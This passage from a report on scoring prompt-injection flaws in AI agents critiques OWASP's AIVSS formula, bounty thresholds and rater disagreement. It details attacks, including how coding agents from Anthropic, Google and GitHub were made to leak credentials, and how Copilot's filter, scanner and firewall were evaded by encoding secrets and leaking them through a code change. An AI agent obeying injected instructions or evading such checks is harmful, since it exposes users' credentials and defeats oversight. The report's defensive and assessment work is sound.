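| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

CVSS rates three of the ten examples critical, three high, three medium and one low. AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. The three it rates high include even the untraceability example, a programming error that leaves gaps in an agent's logs.

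Some of the factor marks are generous. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP gives full marks for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. Under OWASP's rubric, an agent gets full marks only if it can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and half marks if it can change only its prompts or configuration. With half marks, the score would be 6.7, or medium. In the identity example, several marks describe the attacker's deepfake agent rather than the system under attack.

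*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, is stricter. It gives marks for self-modification only if the agent can change its own code, prompt, configuration or policy while running, and for non-determinism only if a model's decision helps the attack succeed.

Careful scoring would not fix the formula itself. Under the published formula, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 reaches 9.8 when every factor is set to its maximum, even if the only harm shown is a few inaccurate answers. A harmless flaw, with a CVSS score of 0, reaches 9.7 with the same settings. A sensible rater would not score a harmless flaw, but OWASP's step-by-step procedure makes no exception for a CVSS score of 0.

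### How the formula blurs high and critical

The uplift is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it brings scores closer together. Suppose one injection makes the mail assistant send a single harmless file, and another lets the attacker read everything and send anything. Their CVSS 4.0 scores are 6.9 and 9.3. With a factor sum of 5.0, their AIVSS scores are 8.4 and 9.6, which halves the difference.

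The CVSS score needed for a critical rating also depends on the agent. By the same formula, a flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 5.0 is critical if its CVSS score is at least 8.0. With a factor sum of 8.0, a CVSS score of 5.4 is enough, although that score is only medium severity in CVSS.

Tool access is only one of ten factors in AIVSS, although an agent's tools largely determine what an attacker can do with it. If a flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, reducing the agent's mark for tools from full to 0 lowers the AIVSS score by 2.9 × 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.3. The score may fall much further if the rater also recalculates the CVSS part, since an agent without tools can do less damage, but most of that drop comes from CVSS rather than the part designed for agents.

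The non-determinism factor can make an unreliable attack score higher than a reliable one. In the memory manipulation example, an insider poisons the database that a company's public relations agent consults. OWASP gives non-determinism half the maximum score, partly because the attack works reliably. If the agent's behaviour had been erratic enough for the maximum, the overall score would have risen from 8.9 to 9.1, which is rated critical.

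OWASP does say that a large uplift on a minor flaw means the agent's deployment is the main source of risk, so the owner should limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on a patch. This is good advice for goal manipulation, because there may be no single bug to patch.

But such limits lower the score only modestly. Removing the assistant's memory entirely would lower the goal manipulation score from 7.1 to 6.3. To get a low rating, the owner would have to cut the factor sum from 6.5 to 2.0. Three of the 6.5 points are for language, non-determinism and opacity, which are hard to remove from anything built on a language model. Even with every other factor at zero, those three would keep the score at 4.4.

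### How safeguards rule out a critical rating

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, so a flaw can score at most 8.3 with partial mitigation and 6.7 with strong mitigation. However much harm a flaw does, it can therefore be rated critical only if safeguards are weak or absent.

This means the line between weak and partial safeguards matters a lot, and OWASP doesn't draw it clearly. Its definition of partial mitigation includes safeguards that nobody has validated under realistic conditions, but elsewhere it tells raters to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated safeguards. Under the first rule, a vendor could add an untested injection filter and lower the score in the tool misuse example from 9.9 to 8.2. The flaw would then be rated high, and its score would be below its CVSS score of 9.4, which is supposed to be the floor.

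Strong safeguards have the opposite problem, because they can't lower a score by more than a third. The tool misuse example would still score 6.6 even if the safeguards made the damage impossible. OWASP justifies this limit by saying that agents behave in ways validated safeguards can't fully cover. It calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. Until then, if an enforced limit rules out some of the harm, it makes more sense to recalculate the CVSS score without that harm than to apply a flat discount.

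### Decimals, and two versions of one score

OWASP warns against reading the decimals in AIVSS scores closely. The scores are ordinal, which means they rank flaws but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. Raters should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and never average the scores of several flaws. They should still act on a difference that crosses a severity boundary, such as the one between 6.8 and 7.2.

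CVSS scores are ordinal too, but the AIVSS formula subtracts, multiplies and adds them. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool for ranking flaws in agents, avoids arithmetic for this reason. It sorts flaws first by whether an assessor has confirmed that a risk is present in the agent, and then by CVSS severity. But it takes the severity labels from CVSS, so it can't help anyone decide whether a flaw should be rated critical or high.

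The choice of formula makes a big difference to the score. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum and multiplied the result by 0.97. OWASP said at the time that it considered the flaw and the agent equally important. Tool misuse scored 8.7 (high) under that version and scores 9.9 now. The factor sum rose only from 8.5 to 9.0, so most of the increase comes from the new formula.

*Beyond the Mandate* still used the old formula in August, and eight of its 48 threats to agent payments reached the high band. The last column here shows the scores from the new formula for the same inputs.

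| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the agent's context before the user signs a payment authorisation | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (high) | 9.4 (critical) |
| Reusing a valid payment authorisation | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (medium) | 9.3 (critical) |

The two versions have slightly different lists of factors, so a full rescoring might change the sums. Such a change would hardly matter for the second threat, because under the new formula a factor sum of 0.5 is enough to raise a CVSS score of 8.9 to critical. An AIVSS score therefore means little without the version number.

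### The planned decision tree

OWASP is also working with partners on a decision tree based on SSVC, which it intends people to use alongside the scores. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft of the tree, asks three questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no known exploit, a public one, or an active attack?
- **Agentic impact level:** is the agent a closely supervised "copilot" that can't run code, a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one field, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and change its own logic?
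- **Systemic impact:** would a compromise be contained, significant for a major business function, or critical to the whole organisation or public safety?

The answers lead to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. Suppose someone publishes an email that gives an attacker full control of the mail assistant, which probably counts as a specialist. If the attack affects only one user's data, the impact is contained and the fix is scheduled. If it would disrupt a major business function, the fix is out-of-cycle. Once attackers start using the email, the first case rises to out-of-cycle and the second to immediate.

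The tree deals with the spread of harm more directly than the formula does, and agent features can't make a contained flaw with no known exploit urgent, however many there are. But the tree measures priority rather than severity. It also treats the loss of a single user's data as negligible for the organisation, which may be true even if the user loses their savings. Although OWASP says the tree will help translate scores into decisions, the draft doesn't use the AIVSS score.

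### Can organisations keep the scores up to date?

Westcott thinks most organisations can't use AIVSS effectively. His employer, Spektion, has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that looks for risky behaviour in running programs, whether or not they have a catalogued flaw. Spektion doesn't use AIVSS, but it labels its findings with two other frameworks, including another OWASP list.

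One of his objections is that AIVSS needs a published CVE to start from. This seems to overstate the requirement, since the formula needs only a CVSS score, which anyone can calculate. OWASP's examples have no CVE identifiers, and neither do the payment threats in *Beyond the Mandate*.

Westcott's point about expertise is more persuasive. He expects that only developers will know enough to do the scoring. The developer of an agent knows how it plans and what it logs, but the customer decides several of the scoring factors, including how much autonomy the agent has and which tools it can reach.

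The scores also go out of date quickly. OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a change might affect the risk, such as a new tool, model or memory store. Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's Codex between January 1 and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed the risk, as he assumes, a customer would have had to rescore a single flaw more than 15 times in that period. A small change to one factor rarely moves a severe flaw out of its severity band, though. Any rating that depends on an agent's effective permissions, including an environmental score in CVSS, has the same problem.

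## How much proof does a critical rating need, and why do raters disagree?

The evidence for a critical rating should include at least one completed attack that did critical harm under realistic conditions, and a count of the attempts it took. The attack needn't work every time if the attacker can keep trying. Raters who accept the same evidence may still disagree because they apply different rules.

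### Attacks that work only sometimes

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so an email that hijacks the mail assistant today may fail tomorrow. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the hostile email works 8% of the time. The chance that 25 emails all fail is 0.92²⁵, or about 0.12, so an attacker who sends 25 has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. With nine emails, the chance is already better than even.

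Measured success rates usually rise more slowly than this. The table compares the formula with three sets of results. The oldest is from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Claude Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the two newest models are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

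| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula gives too high a figure here because each single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose the hostile email works 16% of the time on half of all users' assistants, because of how they are set up, and never on the other half. The average is still 8%, but an attacker who sends 25 emails to one randomly chosen user has only a 49% chance of success, because extra attempts don't help against the half that always resist.

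Independence also fails when one attempt affects the next. If the mail provider blocks the sender after three suspicious messages, the other 22 never arrive. But an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. CAISI's testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, wrote new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%.

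### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a hijack only if it can be reproduced at least half the time. This threshold determines eligibility, not severity. OpenAI may also pass a report to its separate security bounty.

The rule makes reports much easier to check. A triager who tries an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work if its success rate is 50%, but only about a 10% chance if the rate is 2%. Fixes are easier to check too. If an attack still worked half the time after a fix, it would have only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. For an attack that worked 2% of the time, the vendor would need about 170 failures in a row to be equally confident in the fix.

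The rule is also less strict than the success rates above suggest. Those rates cover many attack texts, most of which fail, whereas a bounty report is about one text that has already worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on the models those attacks had originally broken, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. So even if a well-defended model is hard to break the first time, the same text may break it again fairly easily.

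The main objection to the rule is that stealing a file does the same harm even if the attack usually fails. The rule would exclude the email that works 8% of the time, although an attacker who sends it to a thousand users would expect about 80 successes. OpenAI also doesn't say how many trials the finder must run. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, while one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

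A 50% threshold is therefore a reasonable way to limit a triager's workload, but a poor test of severity. A better test is how likely the attack is to succeed within the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. Twenty-five attempts seems modest against an assistant that reads any incoming email, but if an agent locks the account after one suspicious request, the single-attempt rate is the right one.

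### Hijacks that don't complete the attack

An agent can start following an attacker's instructions without finishing them. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured the two outcomes separately. They ran agents on working copies of GitLab, a site for developing software, and a forum similar to Reddit. The user asked for something simple, such as a comment on a post. The attacker could only write what any user of the site could, such as a new issue or a comment. Each attack had one of 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project or becoming its owner.

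The agents, which used OpenAI and Anthropic models, began to follow the attacker in 16% to 86% of runs but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The agent that began to follow the attacker most often, in 86% of runs, achieved the attacker's goal in 17%. Another began to follow the attacker in half of its runs and achieved the goal in less than 4%.

The published version of *WASP* describes the agents as having "security by incompetence", because they often weren't capable enough to finish the attacker's task. That protection disappears as agents improve, so a vendor shouldn't use it to justify a lower rating. An unfinished attack can also do some harm. One of the attacker's goals was to have the agent create an access token and send it to the attacker's website. An agent that creates the token but never sends it gives the attacker nothing, but it leaves the user with a credential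 they didn't ask for.

A published success rate can also leave out attacks that did harm. The competition's rates mostly exclude attacks that the agent revealed to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met both conditions in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. When the action is theft, the rate of harmful actions is the relevant one, because telling the user doesn't undo the theft.

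The result can also depend on who or what judges it. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks had compromised the agent, while a fixed set of checks on the same runs gave 15.4%. A rater can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking whether a file arrived or a record changed.

When the agent encounters the attacker's text also matters. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a small study from May, placed malicious instructions at different points in a five-turn run. With GPT-4o-mini, an old model, attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the instructions came at the first turn and never when they came at the fifth. Some attacks failed because the agent finished before it reached the instructions, which a vendor that tests only short tasks could mistake for resistance.

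Averages can also hide differences in harm. CAISI's 57% success rate was an average across five tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. In the most elaborate task, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and send the user a ransom demand. CAISI found that success rates varied widely between tasks, and that the script attack worked often and could do serious damage. The script attack deserves a critical rating on its own evidence, whatever the average.

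### What a report should show

A finder can support a critical rating by showing one completed theft of sensitive data. To support a claim of full compromise, the finder has to show that the attacker can choose what the agent does. For the mail assistant, that means four things:

- **Arbitrary arguments.** The finder changes the search terms and the recipient, and the assistant uses the new ones. Ideally, the triager chooses them, so that the finder can't select the few that happen to work.
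- **Several tools.** The attack works with the inbox, the file search and the mail tool, including at least one that the user's request didn't need.
- **Real permissions.** The test uses an ordinary account with the product's usual settings, and leaves approval prompts on if customers normally have them.
- **A completed effect.** The file reaches an outside mailbox that the finder controls. A reply in which the model claims to have sent it isn't enough, because the model may be wrong.

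CAISI's ransom task would satisfy much of this list, since it uses several tools in one run. But it follows a fixed script, so the finder would still have to show that a different script works.

The finder should also report every attempt, including failures, along with the model version, the date and where in the task the agent encountered the malicious text. The model version matters because a success against a strong model is good evidence about weaker models, but a success against a weak model isn't good evidence about stronger ones. The 44 attacks in the competition's test set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same pattern.

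Testing every possible call is unnecessary. If the triager picks three unrelated calls and the attacker's text produces all three, it would be unreasonable to object that a fourth might fail. If only one call works, the finder has shown only that the attacker can trigger that call.

### Coding agents hijacked through GitHub

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan described an attack that made coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak credentials. The agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that can start a program automatically when someone posts an issue or proposes a code change. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that two researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped him.

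Anthropic's agent, Claude Code Security Review, checks proposed changes for security flaws. It inserted each proposal's title directly into its prompt, so Guan wrote a title containing instructions. The agent ran his commands, found an Anthropic key and a GitHub access token on the machine, and posted them in a comment as a "security finding".

Guan reported this in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens. After confirmation that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid Guan $100. The score barely changed because the flaw was already critical, even though a stolen GitHub token can give an attacker access to the project's code as well as its AI account.

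The payment was one-fiftieth of the minimum that HackerOne's guide recommends for a critical flaw. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company added security advice to the documentation and blocked the command he had used to list the credentials, but he points out that another command can read the same data.

Google's agent responds to GitHub issues. The researchers added a fake section of "trusted" content to an issue, and the agent published its own Gemini key in a comment. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337, according to Guan, though The Next Web describes the amount as undisclosed.

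GitHub's Copilot agent had three further protections, and Guan got past each of them:

1. He hid instructions in a part of an issue that the website doesn't display. Someone who saw only the innocent text could then assign the issue to Copilot.
2. A filter removed credentials from the environment in which Copilot ran commands, but not from the programs that had started it. Copilot listed the running programs and found four credentials there.
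3. A scanner looked for text that resembled a credential. Copilot encoded the list, so the scanner found nothing.
4. A firewall blocked most outside addresses but allowed GitHub itself. Copilot saved the encoded list in a proposed code change, where the attacker could download it.

GitHub first closed the report as "Informative", saying it knew of the issue and couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with code from the product showing that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500, but described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

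| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent leaked | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | A Gemini key | Four credentials |
| What the victim had to do | Nothing | Nothing | Assign the issue to Copilot |
| Vendor's assessment | 9.3, then 9.4 | Accepted, with no score reported | "Informative", then reopened |
| Payment | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| CVE identifier or public advisory | None | None | None |

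Guan's evidence is strong by the standards above. He tested real products, his commands ran, and the credentials ended up where an attacker could read them. The main uncertainty is how many projects were exposed. When an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, GitHub by default withholds secrets from the programs that the proposal triggers, though Guan notes that some projects change this setting. A critical rating is fair for those projects, but a project that keeps the default is much safer from the attack on Anthropic's tool.

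None of the vendors published a CVE identifier or an advisory. The Next Web points out that automated scanners therefore won't flag the problem, so people who still use an old version may never learn of it. The lack of a CVE record also meant that nobody outside the companies published a second score. EchoLeak's two conflicting scores are public only because that flaw had a CVE record.

### How consistently people score flaws

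Little research has examined how consistently people rate prompt injections, but studies of ordinary software flaws show that raters often disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each used CVSS 3.1 to score four flaws from written descriptions.

The participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws where the researchers examined it, and their agreement was barely better than chance. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Raters are therefore unlikely to agree on scope for an assistant and its mailbox.

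The participants also disagreed about user interaction. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves malicious code on a website, and it runs when someone visits the page. FIRST counts that visit as user interaction in its examples, but only 58% of participants did. Raters must likewise decide whether asking the mail assistant for a summary counts as interaction.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% gave a different band. Some of the test cases were borderline, such as a server that reveals its software version, so people may be more consistent about serious flaws. The participants were volunteers with an average of 6.5 years' experience of CVSS.

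Experience didn't make the raters' answers more accurate. Those who used the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of raters had never read them. The median assessment at work took five minutes, which is little time to decide where to draw the boundary between an agent and its mailbox.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) studied published scores. By January 2025, about 44,000 flaws had CVSS 3.1 scores from both the National Vulnerability Database and another organisation, often the vendor. The two scores differed for about 61% of the flaws in the paper's regression analysis. Disagreements clustered around attack complexity, user interaction and impact.

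In that analysis, vendors that disagreed with the database gave scores about 1.2 points higher, relative to the database's, than other kinds of organisation did. This is evidence that vendors don't generally score their own flaws low, though some may still do so.

Some organisations also give different ratings to flaws that look the same. The researchers grouped Microsoft's flaws by identical description, weakness type and product, and found 159 groups with at least two flaws. Microsoft had given different ratings within 75 of them. These aren't necessarily mistakes, because the flaws may differ in ways the descriptions don't show, but an outsider can't tell.

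### Disagreements about facts and about rules

To find out why scores differ, Zhang and colleagues consulted the database's staff, six organisations that issue CVE identifiers and seven other experts. They identified eight causes, six mainly about facts and two about how to apply the rules. The last column shows how each could arise with the mail assistant.

| Cause | Facts or rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
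| Products have different settings | Facts; both scores may be right | One vendor ships the assistant with sending switched off |
| The flaw has a different classification | Facts | One rater assesses the injection, another a faulty mail tool |
| A rater doesn't publish the reasons | Facts | The vendor records a scope change without explaining it |
| The record contains an error | Facts | It says a click is necessary when it isn't |
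| The description lacks detail | Facts | It says "hijack" but doesn't name the tools |
| One rater has private information | Facts | Only the vendor has the working email |
| Raters choose different attack paths | Rules | One scores a reliable leak of subject lines, another an unreliable theft of the whole mailbox |
| The specification is ambiguous | Rules | It's unclear whether asking for a summary is interaction |

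Thin descriptions and private information were the most common causes of disagreement in the researchers' 12 examples, each applying to five. Better evidence can resolve such disagreements. Anthropic changed its score after learning that an attacker could take GitHub tokens, and GitHub reopened Guan's report after he showed it the code behind its own filter.

Evidence can't settle whether a known design weakness should count as a vulnerability, or whether an attack that works 8% of the time is reliable enough. Two raters could watch the same test of 25 emails, agree that two worked, and still rate the flaw differently. They should publish the metric values they chose and the rule behind each one, so readers can see which choice led to the different ratings.

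Raters can disagree even when some of them have carried out the attack. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had implemented an attack on runC, a program for running isolated containers, to score the flaw. The analysts decided that the attacker needed high privileges because the attack required administrator rights inside the container. The database, Red Hat and Canonical had all recorded that the attacker needed no privileges.

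Published scores have become more consistent since then. Between February 2025 and March 2026, 16% of organisations typically differed from the database on at least one metric, down from 48% before. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer also fell, from over 20% to 2.4%, which may have helped. But the comparison counts a flaw as agreed when the database has no score of its own, so part of the improvement could come from the database scoring fewer flaws itself.
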